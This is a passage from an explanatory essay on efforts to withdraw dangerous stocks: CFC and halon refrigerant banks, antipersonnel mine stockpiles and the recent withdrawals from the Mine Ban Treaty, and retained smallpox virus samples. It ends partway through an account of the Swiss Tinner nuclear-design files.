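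They then estimated how the banks would affect the Antarctic ozone hole. They measured recovery by the year in which chlorine and bromine over Antarctica, weighted by how much ozone they destroy, fall back to their 1980 level. If the banks go on leaking, that year is 2080. Destroying every CFC bank in 2020 would have brought it forward about six years, to 2074, and destroying them all in 2000 would have brought it forward to 2067.

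CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Leaks between 2020 and 2100 would warm the climate as much as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than the 7 billion tonnes that the European Union's 2030 climate pledge was then projected to save. But the banks had already released the equivalent of 25 billion tonnes between 2000 and 2020. By 2020, it was too late to prevent nearly three-quarters of the warming that a complete clean-up in 2000 could have avoided.

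These figures are upper limits, because nobody could collect all the gas. If the delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the amount recovered, recovering a quarter of the 2020 bank would have shortened it by about a year and a half.

The 2022 follow-up extended the method to ten gases and separated the banks by type of equipment. Lickley and colleagues again found larger banks than the official assessments had suggested, and inferred that producers had under-reported nearly every chemical, by about 9 per cent for CFC-12 and 12 per cent for CFC-11. HCFCs, which first replaced CFCs and do less damage to ozone, made up more than three-quarters of the total by weight. Weighted by damage to ozone, CFC-11 and CFC-12 together made up 46 per cent, and halons, used in firefighting, another 46 per cent. The breakdown by equipment also helps to decide where to send collectors, since gas is easier to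 recover from refrigeration systems and fire extinguishers than from foam. The follow-up treats the lifetimes of the gases as known, but a 2021 paper by some of the same researchers suggests that those for CFCs are somewhat too long.

More recent totals tend to combine the ozone-depleting gases with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), later replacements that don't deplete ozone but do warm the climate. Mercado and Brack (2026) collect several of these totals in *Evaluating options for sustainably financed action on ODS and HFC banks*, a report for the campaign group the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA). The Climate and Ozone Protection Alliance, a partnership that Germany helped to launch, puts the 2022 bank at 7.7 million tonnes of gas, equivalent to 13.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. A committee of the Protocol's technology panel estimated less gas, about 6 million tonnes, but a larger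 climate effect of 16 billion tonnes, because it included some chemicals with a stronger warming effect. The EIA and two other groups had estimated 24 billion tonnes. With estimates this far apart, nobody could verify compliance with a treaty obligation to destroy, say, half the bank.

The Protocol's scientific panel has published the summary of its 2026 assessment and is due to release the full report at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Members have also asked the technology panel for a global study of used and unwanted refrigerants, to be ready in 2027.

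### What waiting costs

If a bank of 100 units leaks 4 per cent of its remaining contents each year, it holds 96 units after one year and about 92 after two. After twenty years it holds 100 × 0.96²⁰, or about 44 units, and the other 56 have escaped into the air.

Suppose a government recovers 30 units at the start of the first year. The remaining 70 units leak at the same rate, so after twenty years about 31 are left and 39 have escaped. If the government instead waits until year 20 and recovers 30 per cent of what is left, it collects 13 units and also leaves about 31. The remaining bank is the same size in both cases, but waiting lets 17 more units into the air. If a technician's visit costs the same however much gas the machine still holds, the late programme also pays more than twice as much per unit recovered.

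The leak rate determines how much the delay matters.

| Share of the bank leaking each year | Units left after 20 years | Units saved by recovering 30 at the start | Units saved by recovering 30 per cent in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent (slow-leaking foam) | 67 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 per cent | 44 | 30 | 13 |
| 15 per cent (leaky refrigeration) | 4 | 30 | 1 |

Gas in leaky refrigeration equipment is the easiest to collect, but almost all of it is gone after twenty years. Foam loses its gas more slowly, so governments have more time to collect it, but the foam is stuck to other materials, and shredding an old refrigerator can release much of its gas at once. The constant leak rate in this example does not account for such sudden losses.

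### Why so little was recovered

An old household refrigerator holds less than a kilogram of CFCs in its cooling circuit and foam together, so collecting a tonne takes more than a thousand refrigerators. Destroying the gas is often cheaper than collecting and transporting it. Mercado and Brack report that destruction costs $2 to $3 a kilogram in a large commercial kiln, about $8 in a cement kiln and more than $20 in a small plasma unit, and that collection and transport add $10 to $15. They put the full cost of a comprehensive programme at $20 to $30 a kilogram, and costs rise further in rural areas.

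Some CFCs warm the planet about 10,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so at $25 a kilogram, preventing the equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $2.50. By comparison, a permit to emit one tonne in the European Union cost about $88 in December 2025. But the climate benefit does not go to the technician who captures the gas. He has to spend time on the work and find a cylinder and somewhere to take the gas, and he can often buy new refrigerant for less than a reclaimed batch would cost. Venting the gas is quick and hard to detect. In developing countries, 60 to 80 per cent of technicians typically have no certification.

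According to Mercado and Brack, even mature programmes in Australia, Japan and the European Union capture only 20 to 30 per cent of the refrigerant in equipment that reaches the end of its life. New Zealand has reached 11 per cent.

Early disposal projects in poorer countries destroyed very little of the bank. The Protocol's Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay for developing countries' work under the treaty, supported trial projects in nine countries between 2009 and 2014. Together they destroyed 392 tonnes, mostly CFC-11 and CFC-12. If the CFC-11 bank alone held about a million tonnes in 2010, that total equals less than 0.05 per cent of it.

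The projects did show that the work was technically possible, but also that small volumes can make it very expensive per kilogram. The Fund approved about $2.1 million for a Chinese project that destroyed 195 tonnes, or $11 a kilogram, and $912,000 for a Nigerian one that destroyed 1.5 tonnes, or roughly $600 a kilogram including setup. Turkey paid only about $2 a kilogram for the destruction itself. Mercado and Brack credit economies of scale, but Turkey had just 9.2 tonnes and sent it to Poland, so access to an existing plant looks like the better explanation.

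The Fund then supported no more projects of this kind until 2022, when it began funding national inventories of unwanted gas and plans for collecting it. According to the Ozone Secretariat's briefing note *Kigali Amendment* (2026), 127 developing countries are receiving this support. The money comes to around $90,000 a country, which might pay for counting the gas but not for collecting it. The Fund's governing committee will not consider until 2027 whether to pay for carrying out the plans. By then most CFC refrigeration equipment will have been leaking for decades.

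### Ways to pay for it

It is harder to decide who should pay for destroying the gas than how to destroy it. Everyone benefits for many decades from each tonne kept out of the air, but the costs arise early and increasingly in developing countries, which held 4.7 million of the 7.7 million tonnes in the 2022 estimate.

Some companies already pay for CFC destruction by selling carbon credits, which buyers can use to offset their own emissions. Tradewater, a US company, worked with Ghana to destroy more than 15 tonnes of CFC-12 from old refrigerators and earned over 150,000 credits. California allows credits for six CFC refrigerants if they come from the United States and are destroyed there. Mercado and Brack would exclude voluntary credit markets and advise against the international markets linked to climate treaties. Credits have paid for emission cuts that would have happened anyway, and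 an earlier UN-backed scheme gave factories a reason to make more of a greenhouse gas so they could be paid to destroy it. Developers also tend to take the most potent gases and leave the rest to the host country.

Credits for destruction could also, in principle, make room for an equal amount of new production, because the Protocol's definition of production lets a country subtract what it destroys. If countries use the international markets anyway, Mercado and Brack want them to fund only destruction, let the host country choose which gases to destroy, stop the destroyed volumes from justifying new supply, and leave permanent facilities behind.

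Mercado and Brack prefer grants first, then charges on the industry. The grants would come mainly from the Multilateral Fund, with help from the Green Climate Fund, the Global Environment Facility, development banks and individual donor governments. Mercado spent 18 years at the Multilateral Fund's secretariat, which may have influenced the recommendation, but the Fund does have staff and working relationships in nearly every country concerned. The Fund's size is a more serious objection. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years, and most of that has to support the phase-out of newer gases. Mercado and Brack's lower estimate for managing banks worldwide is about $750 million a year.

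National governments can raise money by taxing new gas. Norway taxes HFC imports according to their warming effect and refunds the tax to anyone who sends the gas for destruction. New Zealand charges importers through its emissions trading system and uses the revenue to pay technicians who return refrigerant, at a rate of NZ$40 a kilogram since 2024. Governments can also make producers responsible for the products they sell. German manufacturers help pay to collect old appliances, in proportion to their market share, and Japanese consumers pay a recycling fee when they discard an appliance. A deposit that buyers get back when they return the equipment would work similarly.

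Australia probably has the most convincing scheme. Importers must join a stewardship programme to keep their licences, a levy on imported refrigerant funds it, and technicians receive a rebate for every kilogram they return. The programme had collected more than 10,000 tonnes by 2024. For countries with weak customs services, Mercado and Brack suggest simpler measures, such as a flat charge of $1 or $2 a kilogram on the five or ten largest importers, and bounties paid by mobile phone to technicians, certified or not. Small countries could share a destruction plant or adapt a cement kiln, which in one Indonesian case cost about $50,000 to convert.

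All of these charges depend on continuing sales. They can finance the recovery of HFCs, which companies still sell, and some of the income can go towards recovering older gases. A levy on CFCs would raise nothing, because nobody may sell new ones. Governments could have taxed CFCs in the 1980s and saved the money for recovery, but they would have had to plan for the disposal of refrigerators before banning the gas.

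### Halon, the bank that owners wanted to keep

Halons are relatives of CFCs that contain bromine and put out fires without leaving water or powder. Airlines, armed forces and computer centres relied on them. Bromine destroys ozone more effectively than chlorine, and the Protocol rates halon 1301, used in fixed systems, as ten times as harmful as the same weight of CFC-11. Developed countries stopped making halons at the start of 1994, two years before their deadline for CFCs, although they had no good substitute for some uses, including aircraft engines and cargo holds.

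The existing stock made that possible. In 1992 the Protocol's members decided to allow new production for an essential use only where banked or recycled supplies could not meet the need. Owners who could protect a building another way gave up their halon, recyclers cleaned it, and users with no alternative bought it. Australia set up a national halon bank, and the US Defense Department built a reserve for its own aircraft, ships and vehicles. The European Union ordered most owners to remove their halon systems by the end of 2003 but listed critical uses that could continue, and later set end dates for those uses.

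The halon bank was much easier to manage than the refrigerator bank. The gas sits in labelled cylinders that technicians already weigh and inspect, and a well-kept cylinder loses little until somebody discharges it. Above all, recovered halon has buyers. Italy concentrated on destroying its halon, and the companies selling replacements had to pay for it. They recovered 90 per cent of the stock, according to Mercado and Brack, or at least three times the usual rate for refrigerants.

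Most stored halon will eventually reach the air, through use on a fire, a leak or an accidental discharge, and halons already account for nearly half of the remaining banks' potential to destroy ozone. But destroying clean halon too soon could also do harm. The Protocol's technical advisers have projected that supplies of halon 1301 could run out between the early 2030s and the 2050s. If aircraft still needed it then, airlines would have a strong case for restarting production. Keeping a controlled reserve is a reasonable way to avoid that, provided manufacturers use the time to design halon out of new aircraft.

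### Why stopping production could be enough

The ozone layer is recovering although most of the CFC stock was never withdrawn. The Protocol's 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2080 date above refers to chlorine and bromine levels, so it is not directly comparable with these dates. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

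A single year's ozone hole is much weaker evidence about the long-term recovery. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. The next hole was worse because of the weather, but NOAA (2026), the US agency that measures the hole with NASA, still considers the long-term recovery on track.

The banks have also had less opportunity to slow the recovery than those dates might suggest. Lickley and colleagues attribute most of the improvement up to 2020 to other chemicals, especially methyl chloroform, a solvent that stays in the air for only about five years. Users released it quickly, so its concentration in the atmosphere fell soon after production ended. CFC levels had declined only slightly by 2020. Further recovery depends more on CFCs, and therefore on how much the banks still leak.

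Ending CFC production limited future emissions to the amount of gas that already existed, and each leak reduces what remains. Owners of old refrigerators cannot share the gas without having less of it themselves. Recovering gas from old equipment lowers potential emissions further, but the limit holds even if none is recovered. Ending production sets no such limit for things that their holders can copy, such as computer files.

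The bargain also depended on the harm being slow and roughly proportional to the amount released. One more leaking freezer does little harm, and the atmosphere eventually breaks down what escapes. People could replace their equipment as it wore out because manufacturers had other refrigerants to sell, but those replacements created new banks. The world's HFC bank is still growing and will probably peak around 2030, so negotiators who controlled production one gas at a time have faced the same problem again.

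With hindsight, governments should have paid to collect CFCs from refrigeration systems around 2000, when there was far more gas to collect. Failing to do so delayed the ozone layer's recovery by several years and caused a great deal of avoidable warming. But gaps in the production control may do more harm. The Protocol exempts feedstock because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent of it would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, attribute a delay in the recovery to continuing industrial emissions. Lickley and colleagues had estimated that emissions of one gas, CFC-113, were about ten times what the negotiators' assumption implied, though with wide uncertainty and other possible causes. *Repair delayed* (2026), an article in the Indian environmental magazine *Down To Earth*,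 reports research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris together could delay the recovery by up to a decade, compared with about six years for all the CFCs still in old equipment in 2020.

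## Landmine stockpiles: a four-year deadline and states that left the treaty

The Montreal Protocol allowed banked CFCs to stay in place until old equipment wore out. The governments that banned antipersonnel mines in 1997 instead gave each treaty member four years to destroy its entire stockpile. An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. Armies lay these mines to slow an attack, and one can still kill a farmer decades after the war has ended.

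The Mine Ban Treaty is also called the Ottawa Treaty, after the city where 122 countries signed it in December 1997. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), UN talks had produced only modest limits on mines because every state had to agree, including the heaviest users. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, therefore invited willing governments to write their own ban, which they signed fourteen months later. The treaty allows no reservations, which are exceptions a state can sometimes attach to a treaty when it joins. The countries with the largest stockpiles did not join.

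### Three duties and three timetables

Once the treaty takes effect for a state, that state may not use, make, acquire, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal, and so do charges that a soldier sets off on command.

Article 4 gives each member four years to destroy its stockpile, and the treaty does not provide for an extension. States with chemical weapons had at least ten years, but most mines are much easier to destroy. A typical mine is a small charge of solid explosive in a metal or plastic case, and army engineers can stack large numbers of them in a pit and blow them up.

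Article 5 gives a state ten years to clear the mines already in its soil, and the state can ask for more time. Clearance is far slower than destroying stockpiles because teams have to find each mine first. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, reports that at least fourteen members asked for extensions in 2025. The survey's summary, *Major Findings* (2025), lists 32 members with clearance still to do, 26 of which have been working on it for 20 years or more. Clearance teams destroyed at least 105,640 mines in 2024. At that rate, they would need more than 500 years to destroy as many mines as members have removed from their stockpiles.

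Article 3 lets a state keep mines to train its deminers and test its detectors. The state may keep only the minimum number "absolutely necessary", but the treaty sets no figure, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention sets a limit of one tonne. In 2025, 62 members held mines under this article, and 24 held more than 1,000 each. Finland had the most, with over 15,000.

Training should gradually use up these mines, but often doesn't. The 38 states with the smallest holdings together held 13,453 mines, and ten of those states used a total of 1,714 in 2024. Oman, Burundi, Cabo Verde and Togo have never reported using any. ICBL argues that keeping mines for years without using them could amount to stockpiling, which the treaty forbids. But Angola disposed of its last 511 training mines in 2024, and 45 states that once had mines now keep none.

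### Checking by report

International inspectors watched the destruction of declared chemical weapons, but the Mine Ban Treaty has no inspectorate. Under Article 7, each member sends the UN a first report within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and then one every year. The reports list the mines the state holds, has destroyed and has kept for training. A state completes its Article 4 duty by declaring that it has destroyed its stockpile. Other members can ask it for clarification and vote to send a fact-finding mission.

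Campaigners do much of the checking. ICBL, a network of organisations that shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, has compared governments' reports with other public information since the late 1990s. It acknowledges that this is not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime. Its stockpile figures come mostly from the governments themselves, so a state that hid some of its mines could still be listed as having destroyed them all. Some governments don't report at all. Tuvalu has not submitted its first report, which was due in August 2012, although nobody thinks the country has any mines.

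Self-reporting is probably good enough for most of this stock. An army defending a long border needs very many mines, so a few thousand in a forgotten bunker would not help it much. Most members also had little reason to cheat, because they had chosen to join the treaty without pressure from any major power.

By October 2025, 94 states had declared their stockpiles destroyed, a total of more than 55 million mines. Another 67 members had confirmed that they never had a stockpile, though some had kept mines for training. Sri Lanka, which had declared 77,865 mines, was the most recent to finish, in October 2021. Global Rift reports the same two totals from ICBL's 2026 survey, released on 24 November, so it seems no other state finished in the intervening year.

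### Why Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines

Two members, Greece and Ukraine, still have stockpiles to destroy. A treaty document from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025) describes both as in non-compliance with Article 4.

Greece, Belarus and Turkey all missed their shared deadline of 1 March 2008. Turkey finished in 2011. Greece had more than 1.5 million mines and relied on contractors abroad to destroy them. In October 2014, explosions at a plant dismantling Greek mines in Gorni Lom, Bulgaria, killed 15 people and stopped the work.

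Greece did not sign an agreement with a Croatian company until May 2023. It sent about 8,500 mines to Croatia for destruction that year and about 106,000 the next, leaving 261,347 in Greek depots. In June 2025, Human Rights Watch's *statement on stockpile destruction and mines retained to the mine ban treaty* (2025) noted that more than 100,000 mines had gone to Croatia, while Greece had announced the destruction of 35,000 since a conference the previous November. Human Rights Watch urged Greece to report the number destroyed as well as the number transferred. The company had paused the work early in 2025 to improve its plant. That December, ICBL (2025) told a meeting of the treaty's members that destruction had resumed but that Greece still could not say when it would finish.

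Ukraine had a harder technical problem because it and Belarus had inherited millions of PFM-1 mines from the Soviet army. The PFM-1 is a small plastic mine with a wing that makes it flutter to the ground when an aircraft or rocket scatters it. It contains a liquid explosive, and nobody can disarm it once it has armed itself. Engineers cannot safely take the mines apart or drain them, and blowing them up in a pit releases toxic gases, so destroying them cleanly requires an armoured furnace with equipment to treat the exhaust.

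The main obstacle in Belarus was the lack of such a plant, and the European Union paid for one. In 2010 it gave a Spanish company, Expal, a contract worth about €4 million, and in 2017 Belarus destroyed the last of roughly 3.4 million PFM-1s. Belarus finished nine years late, but the contract cost little more than a euro per mine.

Ukraine's deadline was 1 June 2010, nearly four years before Russia seized Crimea. It has destroyed 3.44 million mines, just over half of its stock, and still declares 3,364,433, all but 605 of them PFM types. It has reported the same remaining stock since 2020, so the full-scale invasion of 2022 cannot be the only reason for the delay. Ukraine now plans to destroy the rest after the fighting ends and it has regained its territory.

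Nobody can currently check that figure. The other 605 mines were in depots in Crimea. In 2024, Ukraine told the other members that it could not count its PFM mines until Russian forces had left the country. Russia may have captured some depots and bombed others. ICBL asked Ukraine to account for the mines still under its control and secure them so they do not end up on the battlefield.

### The stocks outside the treaty

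The treaty never reached most of the largest stocks. ICBL gave these figures for states outside it in 2025:

| State | Antipersonnel mines in stock |
|---|---|
| Russia | 26.5 million |
| Pakistan | 6 million (estimate) |
| India | 4 to 5 million (estimate) |
| China | under 5 million |
| United States | 3 million |

The non-members together may have fewer than 50 million mines, compared with an estimated 160 million in 1999. Most of the difference may come from a corrected estimate rather than the treaty's influence. ICBL had estimated China's stock at 110 million, but in 2014 the Chinese government told ICBL's researchers that it was under 5 million, which accounts for about 105 million of the difference. Nobody outside China knows how officials reached that number, and they may have counted a canister full of small mines as a single item. Several non-members, including Russia, China and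 the United States, have destroyed old mines, but they did so as part of the routine disposal of ageing ammunition.

Twelve countries outside the treaty remained on the ICBL's list of producers in 2025. India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making or developing mines, and the other eight had not promised to stop. The Indian army reportedly received the first of 700,000 mines of a new type at the end of 2021.

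### From the American transfers to the withdrawals

The Biden administration announced on 20 November 2024 that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and announced a second transfer on 2 December. It did not say which types or how many. The United States had suspended exports of these mines in 1992, and Biden's own 2022 policy ruled them out. The ICBL had not conclusively documented a transfer between states since it began its yearly survey in 1999. Ukraine was also violating the treaty, which bars members from acquiring mines. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy called the mines essential for stopping Russian assaults. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern.

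The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty on 18 March 2025, and Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that his government was preparing to leave too. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state that is at war at that point remains a member until the war ends.

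That rule meant Ukraine could not lawfully leave the treaty. On 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, and its draft law would keep the suspension in place until the war with Russia ended. The treaty does not mention suspension, so the government relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which can release a state from some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that it had joined the Mine Ban Treaty trusting in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised not to use force against it.

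ICBL rejects this argument, drawing on a legal analysis by Human Rights Watch. Members promised never to use mines "under any circumstances", so the promise covers war. ICBL also says that a state cannot invoke Article 62 during an armed conflict. ICBL has the better case on the treaty's wording. But under its reading, a country must either leave before an invasion or keep to the ban throughout it, so a government that fears an attack has a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

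The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. They were the first in the treaty's history, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), an announcement by the mine-clearance charity MAG. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined the treaty, which had 162 members by November 2026.

### The argument over military need

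The four defence ministers argued that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in their weapons. The prime minister of Finland, which shares a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, acknowledged that the country faced no immediate military threat but said that leaving the treaty would give it more ways to prepare for a changing situation.

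*Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), examines why Finland changed its position. It finds that the most important cause was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. Other causes included political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy. The study also predicts practical difficulties within NATO, particularly for Sweden, which works closely with Finnish forces and interprets the treaty strictly.

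Some of the armed forces concerned had recently reached the opposite conclusion. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces did not consider antipersonnel mines a critical or necessary capability. In January 2024 Leonīds Kalniņš, the commander of Latvia's armed forces, opposed withdrawal. He argued that mines were only a small part of a system of obstacles and did little against mechanised infantry and heavily armed units, and that soldiers had to watch a minefield day and night even in peacetime. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his country had no need to withdraw at that time, but its defence minister recommended withdrawal three months later.

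ICBL cites these statements against the withdrawals, and they suggest that politicians moved faster than their generals, but they don't settle the military question. Kalniņš was thinking of mechanised units, but Russia now relies heavily on small groups of foot soldiers, against whom antipersonnel mines are more useful. Merilo was describing what was needed at the time. A government could accept both assessments and still want mines for a war five years away, though it would have to explain why other weapons could not serve the same purpose.

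The treaty's defenders also point to the harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and MAG adds that about 84 per cent were civilians. Both figures include casualties from home-made mines and unexploded shells, so they are an imperfect guide to the harm a new stock of factory-made mines would do. Manufactured antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, about three times as many as they caused in 2020. *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026), an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raises the same concern about civilians.

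Finnish officials answer that they will keep the mines in warehouses and lay them only in an emergency. That would protect civilians in peacetime, but somebody would still have to find the mines after a war. The slow progress under Article 5 is good evidence for the treaty's defenders on this point.

### What it takes to rebuild a destroyed stock

Finland destroyed more than a million mines after it joined the treaty in 2012, and now it plans to buy a million new ones for €100 each. *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, takes its details from the Finnish Defence Forces' magazine. The order would include pressure-activated and tripwire mines, and about six Finnish companies could make them.

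As of October 2026, Finland had not signed any contracts. It aims to sign them by the end of 2027, start production by 2028 and receive the full order in the 2030s. The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026) gives 2028 as the date by which Finland should have refilled its arsenal, which is hard to reconcile with production starting so late.

The other four governments have also announced plans for new mines:

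| State | Withdrawal took effect | Stated plans |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 December 2025 | Acquire a new stockpile |
| Latvia | 27 December 2025 | Acquire a new stockpile |
| Lithuania | 27 December 2025 | Produce mines and acquire a new stockpile |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 | Buy one million Finnish-made mines for €100 million |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 | Resume production |

By March 2025, Poland was considering a million mines for its borders with Belarus and Russia, according to press coverage that ICBL cites. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (November 2026) reported that Poland and Finland together planned to make millions of mines.

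States that destroyed their old mines could still make new ones. The treaty's members in 2025 included 36 countries that had once produced mines, among them Finland and Poland. The treaty bans production, but unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it does not require states to demolish their factories. Demolition might not have achieved much, since a mine needs only explosive, a case and a simple fuse, and an ordinary munitions company can supply all three. Volunteers in Ukraine have raised money on social media to make 10,000 mines with 3D printers, although the government maintains that the country does not produce any.

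Cost is not much of a barrier either. The €100 million that Finland will pay over several years is less than 2 per cent of its annual defence spending. Disarmament specialists define irreversibility by the cost and difficulty of reversal, and by that definition Finland's destruction of its mines was only weakly irreversible.

Destroying the stockpile did delay Finland's rearmament, however. If Finland had sealed its million mines in a depot in 2015 instead, it could have taken them out when it left the treaty in January 2026. It now has to hold a tender, set up production and wait until the 2030s for the full order. Until new mines arrive, it has only those it kept for training, about 1.5 per cent of the old stock. Other governments have years of warning about the new stock, and a future Finnish government could still cancel or reduce the order.

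Each withdrawing government also had to take the decision through parliament, give six months' notice and defend itself against criticism from the UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross and at least 22 other members. This did not stop any of them, and ICBL considers the reaction from the remaining members relatively muted.

When Ukraine declared the treaty suspended, fifteen years after its deadline for destroying its stockpile, it still had more than three million mines on record. It therefore did not have to rebuild its whole stock.

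## Smallpox, nuclear designs and gun files: attempts to withdraw information

Finland's stockpile shrank with each mine it blew up, but a deleted file is easy to replace from any surviving copy. Governments have still tried to withdraw dangerous information, or dangerous things that people could rebuild from information. The number of holders varied widely. Two laboratories held the smallpox virus, a smuggling ring of uncertain size had a set of nuclear weapon designs, and the files for a printable pistol had been downloaded some 100,000 times.

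### Smallpox: two laboratories and a published genome

Smallpox killed up to 30 per cent of the people who caught it, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). The last known cases followed a laboratory escape in England in 1978, and WHO declared the disease eradicated two years later. Dozens of laboratories had kept samples of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. WHO persuaded them to destroy the samples or hand them over, and since the mid-1980s only two laboratories have officially held live virus, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other in Russia, now at VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia.

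The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states set policy, decided in 1996 that both laboratories should destroy their stocks in June 1999. As the date approached, members extended it to 2002 at the latest. In 2002 they let the laboratories keep the virus, without naming a year, until research had advanced far enough for members to agree on a new date. In 2011 Iran led the opposition to a plan backed by the United States and Russia, and members postponed the decision for another three years, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. They discussed it again in 2014, 2016 and 2019 without setting a date.

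The smallpox virus's genome was public throughout this time. Russian and American scientists had published complete sequences in the early 1990s, partly to prepare for destroying the samples, since some research could then continue without them. Those sequences later weakened the case for destruction.

WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), a report to the Assembly, describes how the argument shifted. In 2015 an independent group advising WHO concluded that advances in synthetic biology, which includes building genetic material to order, had increased the risk of smallpox returning. In 2016 WHO's advisory committee on variola heard that scientists had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from manufactured DNA. A journal published the work in January 2018.

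Horsepox is not smallpox, but after the report few people could maintain that destroying the two smallpox stocks would end the risk. Supporters of destruction had previously needed to worry mainly about hidden or forgotten samples, but now they also had to consider the possibility that somebody would make the virus. They could still argue that destruction would rule out an accident or theft at the two laboratories, which is a real benefit but smaller than ending the threat for good.

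Both supporters and opponents of destroying the remaining smallpox virus cited its published genome. In 2014 Inger Damon of the CDC, one of the two institutions that held the virus, and two co-authors argued that the available sequences made final destruction "problematic" and that the world needed more research on vaccines, as The Scientist reported. The medical writer Gareth Williams replied that the sequences made the intact virus "pretty redundant as a research tool", according to The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?* He also pointed to the danger of an escape and to the Soviet Union's work on smallpox as a weapon.

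Opponents of retention also worry about what the laboratories might do with the virus. According to a briefing reproduced in Global Health Watch's *Smallpox eradication*, many governments reacted with "grave concern" in 2005 to American plans to genetically alter the virus. WHO's recommendations now prohibit genetic engineering of variola.

The disagreement is about whether scientists still need live virus to develop protection against smallpox. When WHO's advisory committee considered this in September 2018, most members thought live virus was not needed to develop safer vaccines beyond those already under study, and they were divided over whether it was needed for diagnostic tests. Most did think it was needed for work on antiviral drugs. They particularly wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, which US regulators had approved that July as the first treatment for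 smallpox. The regulators approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021. Supporters of keeping the virus can still argue for better drugs, but that approval met the most specific need the committee had identified.

The Assembly has repeatedly reaffirmed that the laboratories should destroy the remaining stocks, but it has not agreed when, and WHO still calls their retention "temporary". The subject was on the Assembly's agenda again in 2024. Before that meeting, its Executive Board noted the latest report and asked for regular inspections to continue, according to *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing by the campaign network People's Health Movement.

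Gathering the samples into two places made people safer, even though nobody has destroyed the last of them. An accident can now happen at two known sites instead of dozens, and WHO inspects each site every two years. But the official count missed some samples. In June 2014, workers at a US facility found 16 decades-old vials labelled as variola or suspected of containing it, and six of them contained live virus. American authorities had overseen one of the two official stocks for about thirty years without knowing about these vials. WHO staff watched the laboratory destroy them, as they had watched South Africa destroy its stored fragments of variola DNA in January 2014.

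WHO treats large pieces of the virus's DNA much like the virus itself. Under its recommendations, only the two repositories may hold more than 20 per cent of the genome as DNA, and nobody may try to produce live virus from it. The recommendations bind a laboratory only once its government has put them into law or safety rules. They do not restrict the published sequences, so scientists can still read the whole genome.

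Since destroying the samples can't rule out an outbreak, governments also keep vaccines. WHO's 2019 report listed 2.8 million doses in its own store in Switzerland, another 27 million that four countries had pledged, and an estimated 600 to 700 million in stockpiles around the world.

### The Tinner files: nuclear designs in a smuggling case

In 2004 Swiss investigators seized computer files and papers from three engineers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Marco and Urs. They suspected the family of helping to supply Libya's secret nuclear programme through the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear official. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that the computer files came to more than 1,000 megabytes, much of it hard to decrypt. They included designs for nuclear weapons more advanced than one Libya had bought from Khan.

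The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, had already put the Libyan design documents under seal, and they had gone to Washington for safekeeping. The Swiss case was harder because the designs were digital and also evidence in a criminal investigation.

Switzerland's justice ministry learned in July 2006 that the case files contained weapon designs. The United States suggested that Switzerland hand them to a country entitled to possess nuclear weapons, and offered Swiss prosecutors continued access. The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, never considered that option, according to *Fall Tinner* (2009), a parliamentary oversight committee's inquiry report. On 14 November 2007 the Federal Council ordered the destruction of everything the investigators had seized, because nobody had separated the dangerous papers from the rest in time.

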